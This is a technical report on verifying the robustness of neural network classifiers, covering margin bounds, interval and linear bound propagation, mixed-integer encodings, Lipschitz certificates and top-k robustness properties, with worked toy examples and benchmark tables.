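The most direct approach solves K − 1 separate problems, one per rival. In the Vehicle tutorial's sample run, each handwritten digit requires nine queries to the solver Marabou. Dvijotham and colleagues also verify each linear constraint separately. They search for its largest violation, and their method can stop at any time with a valid bound. Separate problems can run in parallel, and one counterexample ends the whole search, but each problem requires analysing the same hidden layers again.

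A single query with the disjunction avoids some of this repetition. Zhang and colleagues define the output condition as the smallest logit difference, so branch and bound can close a subproblem only when all the differences are positive there. All rival classes share the same splits, which saves work if the same neurons matter for several of them, but a split that helps with one class may help little with another.

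Some tools can also move the disjunction into the network. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, add a few ReLU layers that turn the output condition into the sign of a single number. For plain robustness, the idea amounts to computing

s = Σ_{j≠y} ReLU(z_j − z_y)

This sum is positive exactly when some rival's logit exceeds y's. At (0.85, 0.65), where the toy network predicts class 2, the sum is 0.2 + 0 = 0.2. It is zero at a tie, so a test for s > 0 treats ties as safe. Afzal and colleagues' full construction also handles nested "and" and "or" conditions, which most verifiers are not optimised for. Agate similarly merges the network and all the subproblems into one model.

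A mixed-integer program can instead represent the largest rival logit directly. Call it m, and give each rival a variable a_j that is 0 or 1:

maximise m − z_y, subject to m ≤ z_j + M(1 − a_j) for every j ≠ y, and Σ_{j≠y} a_j = 1

The program selects exactly one rival j, for which a_j = 1 and the constraint becomes m ≤ z_j. For the others, a large constant M makes the constraint irrelevant. Maximising therefore selects the rival with the highest logit, and the optimum is the worst-case margin with its sign reversed. The solution also gives the rival and the input that produce that margin.

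Fang and Serra use the same kind of constant to encode ReLUs, and warn that too large a value causes numerical trouble while too small a value makes the model invalid. Here, if M is too small, it could hold m below the true maximum and hide a counterexample, which would produce a false certificate.

### From ten classes to a thousand

Going from 10 to 1,000 classes increases the number of rivals from 9 to 999. If each rival needed a separate, similarly difficult full search, the work would grow 111-fold. In practice, a verifier can reuse much of its work across rivals, because the initial bounds on the hidden neurons depend only on the network and the ball. The mixed-integer program gains one binary variable per rival, which may be few compared with the number of binary variables for the ReLUs.

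Bounds that are quick to compute can also eliminate many rivals before the slower search begins. In the toy network's ball of radius 0.1, z₁ never falls below 1.3 and z₃ never rises above 0.4, which is enough to rule out class 3. But z₂ can reach 1.3, so ruling out class 2 requires a tighter bound on the difference z₁ − z₂. A rival ruled out on the whole ball is also ruled out in every subproblem, so the verifier can drop it.

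α,β-CROWN can do this between two stages. It first computes quick bounds with CROWN and then tightens them with α-CROWN, which adjusts the linear bounds by gradient ascent. The documentation from MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, lists a setting that removes already verified labels between the two passes. It is off by default.

The last column shows how long a tool would have for each rival under the competition's time limits if it ran the K − 1 problems one after another.

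| Benchmark | Classes | Time limit (seconds) | Seconds per rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100 | 11.1 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 480 | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 100 | 0.5 |
| VGGNet-16 on ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,200 on average | 1.2 |

These are time limits rather than measured running times, and the networks differ in size as well as in the number of classes, so we can't tell from the limits how much time extra classes add. Still, with these limits, one full search per rival looks unrealistic for the larger problems unless the searches run in parallel or quickly computed bounds rule out most of the rivals.

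The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks are also harder than a random sample of images. Their designers removed every image that CROWN alone could verify, so each remaining query has at least one rival class that CROWN could not rule out.

### Attacks and proofs bound the same margin

Any input in the ball gives an upper bound on the worst-case margin, because the minimum cannot exceed the value at that input. Gradient attacks look for inputs that make this bound as low as possible. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual method, works in a loop:

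1. Compute how the smallest logit difference changes with each input coordinate.
2. Take a step that reduces it.
3. Move any coordinate that has left the ball back to the boundary, and repeat.

A verifier proves a lower bound on the minimum margin over the ball. If this bound is positive, the network is robust within the ball. If the attack's upper bound is negative, the attack has found an adversarial example. If the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is positive, robustness is still undecided, and verifiers use branch and bound to narrow the gap between the bounds.

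In the toy network, z₁ − z₂ falls as x₁ decreases and x₂ increases, so at radius 0.1 an attack moves the input to the corner (0.9, 0.6), where the difference is 0.2. This value is an upper bound on the worst-case margin. The proof using corners gives a lower bound of 0.2 as well, so the worst-case margin is exactly 0.2.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that came ninth in the 2026 competition, runs PGD first, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if neither the attack nor the bounds settle the question. The vision transformer benchmark excludes images for which PGD found an adversarial example in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, as well as images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify.

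SobolBox, another competition tool, only searches for violations, as an attacker would. It estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports that the property holds if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound", because the true range may be wider.

Many attacks maximise the training loss instead of minimising the margin. Melis and colleagues write the usual cross-entropy loss as log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j − z_y)), which depends only on the logit differences. The loss rises as the differences z_y − z_j fall, so the bounds are reversed from those on the margin. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which adversarial training minimises, and a verifier gives an upper bound, which certified training minimises. Melis and colleagues combine an attack-based term with a certified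 upper bound in one training objective.

With more than two classes, the input with the highest loss does not always have the smallest margin. Suppose y leads its three rivals by 0.1 each at one input, while at another it trails one rival by 0.1 and leads the other two by 5. The loss is 1.31 at the first input and 0.75 at the second, although only the second is misclassified. An attack that maximises the loss would select the first input and could miss the adversarial example. Minimising the smallest logit difference would select the second.

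## Bounding a difference instead of two separate logits

A verifier could bound the margin z_y − z_j from below by subtracting the highest possible value of z_j from the lowest possible value of z_y. This bound is sound but can be far too low, because both logits depend on the same hidden features and may not reach those extremes at the same input.

Suppose a single hidden feature h lies between 0 and 4, and the last layer computes z₁ = 2h + 1 and z₂ = 2h. The margin z₁ − z₂ is always 1. Bounded separately, z₁ lies in [1, 9] and z₂ in [0, 8], which gives a lower bound on the margin of only 1 − 8 = −7. To reach −7, h would have to be 0 for class 1 and 4 for class 2 at the same time. Both intervals are already exact, so a better method for bounding single logits would not help.

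The same thing happens in the toy network at radius 0.1, where z₁ can fall to 1.3 and z₂ can rise to 1.3, but at different corners. Subtracting these bounds gives 0, which is not enough for a certificate, although the true minimum of z₁ − z₂ is 0.2.

### Merging the difference into the last layer

The remedy is to subtract before bounding. The last layer is linear, so each logit has the form z_i = w_i·h + b_i, where h is the vector of hidden features. A verifier can build a new output for each rival class j in three steps:

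1. Subtract the rival's weights from the reference class's weights, giving w_y − w_j.
2. Subtract the biases, giving b_y − b_j.
3. Bound the single output (w_y − w_j)·h + (b_y − b_j) over all hidden features that the ball allows.

In the example, the new weight is 2 − 2 = 0 and the new bias is 1 − 0 = 1. The output is 1 for every h, and any bounding method gives that value. For all rivals together, the merge multiplies the last layer by the specification matrix and involves no approximation.

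### Interval bounds

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, applied the merge to the least computationally demanding bounding method in common use. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes an interval for each neuron, working forward through the network. At a linear layer with weights W and bias b, it turns the midpoints μ and half-widths r of the incoming intervals into new midpoints Wμ + b and new half-widths |W|r, where |W| is the matrix of absolute weights. At a ReLU, it applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval. IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

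If feature k has half-width r_k, bounding the logits separately lowers the margin's bound by (|w_yk| + |w_jk|)r_k, while bounding their difference lowers it by only |w_yk − w_jk|r_k. Bounding the difference therefore improves the bound by 2 min(|w_yk|, |w_jk|)r_k when the two weights have the same sign, and by nothing when they have opposite signs. In the one-feature example, r = 2 and both weights are 2, so the bound rises by 8, from −7 to 1.

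In the toy network, no hidden feature moves z₁ and a rival logit in the same direction, so the merge doesn't improve the interval bounds. IBP gives a lower bound of −0.2 on the margin over class 2 with or without the merge.

Gowal and colleagues measured how the merge affects training. They trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to be robust at radius 0.4, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The figures below are median verified error rates over ten training runs, in percent. Verified error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or the verifier cannot certify. The softplus loss penalises each margin separately, while cross-entropy combines them.

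| Network | Training loss | Without merge | With merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Softplus | 30.09 | 26.21 |
| Small | Cross-entropy | 25.67 | 24.94 |
| Medium | Softplus | 20.24 | 19.96 |
| Medium | Cross-entropy | 18.10 | 18.02 |
| Large | Softplus | 18.32 | 18.03 |
| Large | Cross-entropy | 16.39 | 16.33 |

The gain is large only for the small network with the softplus loss. Gowal and colleagues suggest that larger networks have enough capacity to adapt to a loose bound during training. They evaluated every network with the merge, including those trained without it, so the table probably understates how much a verifier would lose without it.

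Melis and colleagues still write the IBP margin in the unmerged form, as the lower bound on the true class's logit minus the upper bound on the rival's. This bound is valid, but the merged bound is never looser.

### Backward linear bounds

CROWN and related methods work backwards from the output to the input. They write the output as a linear function of the last hidden features, replace each ReLU with a straight line that bounds it, substitute the formula for the layer before, and repeat. The result is a linear function of the input that lies below the output throughout the ball, and its minimum is easy to compute. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) describes CROWN-IBP, which merges the specification matrix into the last weight matrix, uses IBP to bound the hidden neurons, and then runs a backward pass for the margins.

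For the toy network's margin over class 2, the backward pass starts from 2h₁ − 2h₂ − h₃. No neuron changes state at radius 0.1, so the ReLUs need no approximation. Substituting the formulas for the hidden features then gives the exact margin, 2x₁ − 6x₂ + 2, whose minimum at this radius is 0.2.

| Lower bound on z₁ − z₂ at radius 0.1 | Logits bounded separately | Difference bounded as one output |
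|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Backward linear bounds | 0 | 0.2 |

Only the combination of merging and backward bounds certifies the network. Interval bounds fail because they allow h₁ to be lowest while h₂ is highest, even though these extremes occur at different corners of the input region. The backward pass writes both features in terms of x₁ and x₂, so part of their effect cancels.

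The merge also matters when a neuron can switch on or off within the ball. If its input s ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the line u(s − l)/(u − l) bounds the ReLU from above, and any line αs with α between 0 and 1 bounds it from below. A lower bound on the output uses the lower line where the neuron's coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative. If a neuron raises both z_y and z_j, separate passes use its lower line for z_y and its upper line for z_j, as if it had two outputs at the same input. After the merge, the neuron has one coefficient, so the bound uses only one of the lines.

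### Exact solvers

A mixed-integer program represents each hidden feature by a single variable, which both logits share. In the one-feature example, minimising z₁ − z₂ therefore gives 1. Merging the last layer first simplifies the objective but doesn't change this answer. Minimising z₁ and maximising z₂ separately gives a bound of −7 on the difference, even when the solver solves both problems exactly.

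*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses the joint formulation to compute exact robustness radii. For each rival class, its program finds the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation at which the rival's logit reaches that of the correct class. The smallest of these perturbations over all rivals gives the robustness radius. In the toy network, class 2 ties with class 1 at 0.125 and class 3 does so only at about 0.182, so the exact radius is 0.125.

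A verifier that checks each rival class separately must also combine the results correctly. Troxell and colleagues found that one open-source verifier's preliminary solving step appeared to return only the result for the last condition it checked. If an earlier condition had a counterexample and the last one had none, the tool could certify a network that was not robust. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

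### Bounding how fast the margin changes

Another approach bounds the margin's rate of change. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its value changes by at most K times the distance between any two inputs. Let K_ji be such a constant for the difference z_j − z_i between two classes. If the network predicts class j at x, then every input x′ within distance ε of x satisfies

z_j(x′) − z_i(x′) ≥ z_j(x) − z_i(x) − εK_ji

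So if class j leads class i by more than εK_ji at the centre, class i cannot catch up anywhere in the ball.

The alternative is to find separate constants K_j and K_i for the two logits and add them. This assumes that z_j falls and z_i rises as fast as each can at the same time. The sum is always a valid constant for the difference, but it may be much larger than necessary. In the one-feature example, if h changes by at most 1 per unit of input, each logit has constant 2 and the sum is 4, but the difference never changes, so its constant is 0.

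Many certificates use one constant L for the whole logit vector, meaning that moving the input by a Euclidean distance ε moves the logit vector by at most Lε. Let Δ_j and Δ_i be the changes in the two logits. Each can be as large as Lε, so separate bounds allow the margin to shrink by 2Lε. But the two changes are parts of the same vector, so

Δ_j² + Δ_i² ≤ L²ε²

If one logit changes by the full Lε, the other cannot change. The margin z_j − z_i shrinks most when z_j falls and z_i rises by Lε/√2 each, which reduces it by √2·Lε. With a margin of m at the centre, the certified radius is therefore m/(√2·L) instead of m/(2L), about 41 percent larger.

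We can compare these constants on the toy network. Within a Euclidean distance of 0.35 from (1, 0.5), no neuron changes state, so the gradients give exact constants for that region. Class 1 leads class 2 by 1 at the centre, and class 2 limits the radius in every row.

| Constant for the margin | Value | Certified Euclidean radius |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant of z₁ − z₂ | 6.32 | 0.158 |
| K₁ + K₂ | 7.24 | 0.138 |
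| √2·L | 8.46 | 0.118 |
| 2L | 11.97 | 0.084 |

The radius of 0.158 is the exact distance to the nearest input where the two classes tie. The bound √2·L is tighter than 2L, but a constant computed for the specific pair is tighter still because it accounts for the directions in which the two logits change.

### A classifier with a built-in certificate

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the Lipschitz test into the classifier. Their GloRo Nets have an extra output, written ⊥, which means that the network declines to classify the input. If j is the class with the largest ordinary logit, the extra logit is

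z_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (z_i + εK_ji)

If z_j is larger than z_⊥, the network returns class j, and the prediction is certified for radius ε. Otherwise it returns ⊥. The basic version of the construction uses K_j + K_i instead of K_ji, and Leino and colleagues prove both versions correct.

The network can be trained with an ordinary classification loss. Because ⊥ is never the correct label, this loss penalises wrong answers and also correct answers whose margins are too small. Leino and colleagues got better results from a loss that balances accuracy against robustness.

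Multiplying the spectral norms of the layers gives a bound on the Lipschitz constants. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU contributes a factor of 1. With pairwise constants, the factor for the last layer is the length of w_j − w_i, so this method also merges the two logits' weight vectors into one difference. For ℓ∞ balls, Troxell and colleagues bound how far each hidden feature can move, and the corresponding factor is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w_j − w_i.

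These constants do not depend on the input, so the developer can compute them once after training. Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set then took 0.4 seconds, compared with 5.8 and 2,515.6 seconds for two earlier methods. At Euclidean radius 36/255, the GloRo Net classified 58.4 percent of the images correctly with a certificate, compared with 51.3 percent for the better of the earlier methods. These results compare entire training methods, so they don't isolate the contribution of pairwise constants.

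Earlier work had largely dismissed global Lipschitz constants because they are enormous in ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, the product of layer norms was around ten million for a conventionally trained network, too large for a useful certificate. GloRo training reduced it to 15.8. Leino and colleagues also found pairs of inputs between which the GloRo-trained network changes at a rate of 11.0, so its true constant lies between 11.0 and 15.8. For ℓ∞ balls, they found the layer-by-layer product too loose and recommended other methods.

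In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) use the same pairwise test and extend it to top-k predictions. They note that a loose constant makes the network reject more inputs than necessary.

### What stays loose in the hidden layers

The merge keeps track of what two logits have in common, but not of what two hidden neurons have in common. Let s range from −1 to 1, and consider

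ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s − 0.1)

This difference is never negative, because the first ReLU always receives the larger input. Interval bounds place the first ReLU in [0, 1.1] and the second in [0, 0.9], which gives a lower bound of −0.9. Linear bounds with the best choice of α raise this only to about −0.41. If a network's margin were this difference plus 0.1, it would be at least 0.1 everywhere, but neither method could prove it positive.

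Troxell and colleagues built networks on this principle to test verifiers on problems with known answers. Their paired-bias networks contain pairs of convolutional channels that share a filter and differ only in their biases. The logit of the correct class is a positive constant Γ plus the average of the pairs' differences, and every rival logit is 0. That average is never negative, so the margin is at least Γ for every input, whatever the earlier layers compute. Because the rival logits are constant, merging the last layer changes nothing, and all the difficulty of verification comes from the hidden neurons.

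Another construction, called mutually exclusive activation patterns (MEAP), uses pairs of neurons that cannot both be off. For example, one neuron may receive 0.1 + t and the other 0.1 − t. The two inputs sum to 0.2, so the larger is always at least 0.1. A relaxation that treats the neurons independently can still allow both to output zero. The network takes the larger output in each pair, and the correct class's logit is the smallest of these values. The rival logits are again 0.

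They ran five verifiers on 225 robust instances of nine types, with a limit of 600 seconds each. The table shows how many instances each tool certified for the two paired constructions.

| Construction | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| MEAP | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | unsupported |

The tools certified most of the paired-bias networks because they can split a ReLU into its on and off cases when the initial relaxation is too loose. In the example with s, splitting the first ReLU is enough. If it is off, the second is off too, and the difference is zero. If it is on, the linear bounds prove that the difference is not negative. But the paired-bias networks have up to 32 pairs of channels, each applied at up to 256 positions, which can leave too many cases to check in the time allowed.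 Every tool left at least ten of these networks uncertified.

Across all nine types, α,β-CROWN certified 193 instances, the most of any verifier. Every instance was robust, so the eight counterexamples that Marabou, NeuralSAT and nnenum together reported were all false. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these false reports to numerical tolerances. Some occurred when they set the radius to 99.9 percent of the exact robustness radius.

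Networks trained on real data can be just as hard to bound. Troxell and colleagues compared the IBP bound on the margin with the smallest margin they found by sampling points in the ball. For 16 of the 90 problems in an MNIST benchmark, the gap between the two was at least 200,000 times the size of the sampled margin.

Training a network with IBP makes the IBP bounds much tighter. Gowal and colleagues checked their IBP-trained networks with a mixed-integer solver, using a linear relaxation when the solver timed out. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, IBP alone gave a verified error of 68.44 percent, and the solver reduced it only to 67.96 percent. At 2/255 the solver reduced it more, from 55.88 to 49.98 percent.

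A more elaborate method can do worse on networks trained with IBP. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) compares lower bounds on the margin for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way. The mean bound was 2.1 with IBP, −12.0 with CROWN-IBP, and below −150,000 with two other linear methods. IBP corresponds to bounding every neuron with horizontal lines, and training had adapted this network to them. By default, CROWN uses sloping lines, which tend to work better on normally trained networks. With horizontal lines for every neuron, CROWN gives the same bounds as IBP.

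## Top-k sets, membership and order

Many classifiers show the user several classes instead of one. For example, a shopping app may list five products that match a photo. Researchers often measure top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This is the share of photographs whose correct label is among the classifier's five highest-scoring classes.

The top-k set at an input contains the k classes with the largest logits. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so these are also the k most probable classes, and a verifier can ignore softmax here too. Computed probabilities rank the lower classes less reliably than the top one, because underflow can make the smaller probabilities equal. Afzal and colleagues left traffic-sign networks out of their top-k experiments because the predicted class had a confidence of 100 percent on every image and the others had 0.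 Ranking by logits should avoid such ties.

A claim that top-k predictions are robust can mean three different things:

- **Set:** the same k classes are on top at every input in the ball.
- **Order:** the same k classes are on top, in the same order.
- **Membership:** one particular class y is among the top k at every input.

### How many differences each property needs

Let T be the top-k set at the centre of the ball. The set stays the same if every class in T beats every class outside it:

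z_i(x′) − z_j(x′) > 0 for every i in T and every j outside T

This gives k(K − k) differences, or 4,975 for the top 5 of 1,000 classes. Each is a row with one +1 and one −1, as in the specification matrix for argmax robustness. The negation is still a list of comparisons joined by "or", which is how Afzal and colleagues encode a change of the top-k set.

Order takes fewer differences to verify than membership, although it is the stronger property. The first class must beat the second, the second the third, and so on down to the k-th, which takes k − 1 differences. The k-th class must also beat each of the K − k classes outside the set. The total is K − 1 for any k, so 1,000 classes need 999 differences. The other required comparisons follow by transitivity.

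*QuadAttack* (2023) uses linear constraints of the same kind to attack classifiers. The attacker chooses which classes should rank highest, and in what order. With five classes and the target order 2, 3, 1, the constraints are z₂ > z₃, z₃ > z₁, z₁ > z₄ and z₁ > z₅. Because the last layer is linear, a quadratic program can find the nearest hidden features that satisfy all the constraints. The attack then changes the image to move its features toward those.

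In the toy network, the logits at the centre are (2, 1, 0), so the top-2 set is {1, 2}. The properties fail at different radii:

| Property for k = 2 | Holds at every radius below |
|---|---|
| Class 1 first, class 2 second | 0.125 |
| Top-2 set is {1, 2} | 0.182 |
| Class 1 is in the top 2 | 0.182 |
| Class 2 is in the top 2 | 0.5 |

At radius 0.15, classes 1 and 2 can swap places but class 3 stays below both, so the order of the top two can change but the set cannot. Class 2 stays in the top two up to a much larger radius than the one at which the set first changes, because class 2 has the largest logit at the corner where class 3 first overtakes class 1.

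If the order of the top k classes is fixed, so is the set. The set is fixed exactly when each of its classes stays in the top k, because another class can enter only by displacing one of them. The radius for the set is therefore the smallest of its members' radii, which is 0.182 here.

### Why membership is harder to check

For argmax robustness, a verifier can take one rival at a time, since a single rival above y changes the prediction. Membership in the top k doesn't split up like this when k is greater than 1. Class y drops out only if k rivals beat it at the same input. If we count ties as failures, a counterexample consists of an input x′ and a group S of k rivals such that

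z_j(x′) ≥ z_y(x′) for every j in S

The separate worst-case margins don't show whether several rivals can overtake y together. They still give a simple sufficient test:

1. Compute a lower bound on z_y − z_j over the ball for each rival j.
2. Count the rivals whose bound is not positive.
3. Certify that y stays in the top k if the count is below k.

This counting test is sound because a rival with a positive bound never overtakes y, and there are too few other rivals to push y out of the top k. But the test can reject a class that never leaves the top k, because different rivals may overtake y at different inputs.

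A four-class example shows the gap. Let the input be a number t between −1 and 1, and let the logits be z₁ = 0.5, z₂ = t + 0.1, z₃ = −t and z₄ = −2.

| t | Logits | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0.5, −0.9, 1, −2) | 3, 1, 2, 4 |
| 0 | (0.5, 0.1, 0, −2) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1.1, −1, −2) | 2, 1, 3, 4 |

The smallest margins of class 1 are −0.6 over class 2, −0.5 over class 3 and 2.5 over class 4. Two of these are negative, so the counting test fails for k = 2. Yet class 1 never falls below second place, because class 2 scores at least as high as class 1 only when t is at least 0.4, and class 3 does so only when t is at most −0.5, so they never do so at the same t. The three margins are exact, so tighter bounds would not make the test pass.

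Bounding the sum of the two margins does help. The sum, (z₁ − z₂) + (z₁ − z₃), is 0.9 at every t. Because it is positive, at least one margin must be positive, so class 1 outscores class 2, class 3 or both. A verifier can bound this sum as one merged output, just as it bounds a single difference.

A positive sum is sufficient but not necessary, because one rival's large lead can outweigh the other's deficit. If z₂ were 3t, the sum would be −1 at t = 1, even though the two rivals never both overtake class 1 at the same t. Weighting the second margin three times as much as the first fixes this case, since the weighted sum is then 2 everywhere.

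### Exact checks

The direct way to check exactly whether y stays in the top k is to run one query for each group of k rival classes. Each query searches for an input where all k rivals have logits at least as high as y's. This takes 36 queries for k = 2 and ten classes, but about 8 × 10¹² for k = 5 and 1,000 classes.

Quick bounds can make this manageable by ruling out some rivals. A rival whose logit never reaches y's cannot belong to a group that pushes y out of the top k. If eight rivals remain and k is 5, there are 56 groups to check.

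A mixed-integer program can avoid listing the groups by counting the rivals itself. It gives each rival a variable a_j that is 0 or 1, and looks for an input in the ball that satisfies

z_j − z_y ≥ −M(1 − a_j) for every j ≠ y, and Σ_{j≠y} a_j ≥ k

Setting a_j to 1 forces rival j's logit to be at least y's, and the large constant M works as in the encoding for argmax robustness. If no input satisfies all the constraints, y is always in the top k. In the four-class example, setting a₂ and a₃ to 1 would require t to be at least 0.4 and at most −0.5, so the program has no solution.

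This encoding uses only K − 1 binary variables for the output condition, but the hidden ReLUs can still make the search slow.

### When the size of the set may vary

Top-1 accuracy implies top-2 accuracy, but top-1 robustness does not imply top-2 robustness. Leino and Fredrikson prove this with an example in which class 2 cannot overtake class 1 but class 3 can overtake class 2, so the predicted class is stable and the top-2 set is not. The same happens in the four-class example when t stays between −0.3 and 0.3. Class 1 is always first, but class 3 replaces class 2 in second place when t falls below −0.05. In the toy network at radius 0.15, by contrast, the top-2 set is stable but the class in first place can change.

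Leino and Fredrikson wanted a property that becomes easier to satisfy as k grows, as top-k accuracy does. An input has this property, called relaxed top-K robustness, if its top-k set is stable for at least one k from 1 to m. Here m replaces their K, which already stands for the number of classes in this report. Every input with a stable predicted class therefore has the property, and raising m never makes an input lose it.

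Their formal definition is slightly weaker than what their method certifies. It requires that, for every x′ in the ball, some k ≤ m gives the same top-k set at x′ as at the centre, so k may differ from one x′ to the next. Their proof establishes the stronger property that one k works for the whole ball.

In the four-class example with m = 2, the ball of radius 0.65 around t = 0.35 runs from −0.3 to 1. For t up to 0.4, class 1 has the highest logit, as at the centre. Above 0.4, class 2 has the highest logit, but the top-2 set is still {1, 2}. Every input therefore satisfies the written definition, but neither the top-1 set nor the top-2 set stays the same across the ball, so there is no fixed answer of at most two classes that a system could return with a guarantee.

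Afzal and colleagues encode the definition as written, so a certificate from their encoding does not guarantee a single stable set. A user who needs that guarantee can run a separate set query for each k up to m and accept the input if any query succeeds.

Affinity robustness adds a condition on which classes may appear together. The user supplies affinity sets, which are groups of classes that are acceptable to confuse with one another. An input passes if, for some k, its top-k set is stable and fits inside one of these groups. For example, a user could allow the prediction to change from leopard to jaguar, but not to truck.

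### Certifying a stable set with Lipschitz constants

Leino and Fredrikson certify these properties with the pairwise Lipschitz constants K_ji that GloRo Nets use for argmax robustness. For each set size k, they compute the smallest lead that any class inside the set is guaranteed to keep over any class outside it:

lead_k(x) = min over j inside and i outside of (z_j(x) − z_i(x) − εK_ji)

If lead_k is positive, the top-k set is stable within distance ε. The method takes the largest lead_k over k = 1 to m, and the network gives no answer if that value is negative.

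Suppose the logits are (3, 2.6, 1, 0.5) and every εK_ji is 1. The lead is −0.6 for k = 1, 0.6 for k = 2 and −0.5 for k = 3. An ordinary GloRo Net would reject this input because the top two classes are too close. A relaxed one with m = 3 can return the set {1, 2} with a guarantee.

The extra logit for declining, ⊥, equals the highest ordinary logit minus the best lead, here 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. This is below 3, so the network accepts the input. Training works as it does for an ordinary GloRo Net.

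Leino and Fredrikson tested the method at a Euclidean radius of 0.141 on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and EuroSAT, a set of satellite images covering ten types of land use.

| Dataset and guarantee | Certified and correct | Rejected | Accuracy without perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT, standard | 0.749 | 0.204 | 0.862 |
| EuroSAT, relaxed top-3 | 0.908 | 0.073 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 0.281 | 0.640 | 0.473 |
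| CIFAR-100, affinity | 0.323 | 0.599 | 0.520 |
| CIFAR-100, relaxed top-5 | 0.360 | 0.562 | 0.706 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, standard | 0.224 | 0.639 | 0.346 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, relaxed top-5 | 0.277 | 0.447 | 0.537 |

The rows for one dataset use different measures of success. A standard network has to predict the correct class and keep it ranked first. A relaxed network succeeds if the correct class is anywhere in its largest certified set, which may contain five classes. The rise from 0.281 to 0.360 on CIFAR-100 therefore comes at least partly from an easier test. The accuracy column also switches from top-1 to top-5 accuracy.

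Some of the gain seems to come from better training. On CIFAR-100, the relaxed network gave a top-1 guarantee to 5 percent of the images that the standard network rejected.

The certified sets also tend to contain related classes. CIFAR-100 has 20 superclasses of five related classes each, and 78 percent of the relaxed network's certified sets fell within one superclass, although the training did not use the superclasses. Rejecting the other 22 percent would have raised the rejection rate from 56 to about 66 percent. A network trained for affinity robustness, with the superclasses as affinity sets, rejected only 60 percent.

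EuroSAT suits the relaxed property because its labels overlap: one image patch can contain a highway, a river and a field, but it has only one label. The standard network rejected 39 percent of the highway images, and the relaxed network certified 72 percent of those. Many of the certified sets paired "highway" with a type of farmland or with "residential buildings". Such a set is less useful than a single stable label to a user who needs to know whether the picture contains a road.

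Affinity sets can also express a safety rule. The ACAS Xu networks choose among five turn advisories, from hard left to hard right. Leino and Fredrikson made each pair of neighbouring advisories an affinity set, which lets the advisory change by one step within the ball, for instance from "left" to "hard left". Their network certified 80.5 percent of the inputs, and each batch took milliseconds. An earlier method based on formal solvers took 7.6 hours on average for each region it certified, and timed out after 12 hours on 16 percent of regions. The two studies used different networks and chose their radii differently, so the certified shares are not directly comparable.

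### What a general verifier can prove

Afzal and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to check the same properties on networks that had not been trained for those properties. They used k = 2, with 90 queries on MNIST and 305 on CIFAR-10. The entries are percentages of queries.

| Dataset and property | Certified | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 70.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| MNIST, top-2 set | 68.1 | 23.4 | 8.5 |
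| MNIST, relaxed top-2 | 82.2 | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 72.1 | 14.4 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10, top-2 set | 45.2 | 13.5 | 41.3 |
| CIFAR-10, relaxed top-2 | 51.5 | 9.2 | 39.3 |

On MNIST, relaxing the property raised the certified share. On CIFAR-10 the share fell from 72.1 to 51.5 percent, even though every input that satisfies the standard property also satisfies the relaxed one. The drop comes from timeouts, which Afzal and colleagues suspect are caused by the relaxed property's more complicated output condition, in which several "or" conditions must all hold.

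A tool could avoid this loss by running the standard query first and trying the relaxed one only if that fails. On these CIFAR-10 networks, that would certify at least 72.1 percent for the relaxed property. This shortcut does not work for the top-2 set, because the second-place class can change even when the first-place class does not.

### Membership under random noise

Randomized smoothing certifies top-k membership for networks too large for most verifiers. It builds a new classifier by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and ranking the classes by how often the original network predicts them. This uses only the predicted labels, so it does not need softmax.

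Let p_i be the probability that the original network predicts class i under the noise. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, derived a radius R within which a chosen class y stays among the k most probable classes. It is the solution of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_y) − R/σ) = min over t = 1, …, k of Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_t) + R/σ) / t

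Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and P_t is the sum of the probabilities of the t least probable of y's k most probable rivals. The left side is the lowest value y's probability can reach if an attacker moves the input by R. The numerator on the right is the highest value the combined probability of those t rivals can reach.

For y to drop out of the top k, at least k rivals must each reach y's probability. Any t of those k rivals would then have a combined probability of at least t times y's. If, for some t up to k, no t rivals can reach that total, y stays in the top k. This is the same idea as bounding a sum of margins, and it improves on treating each rival separately.

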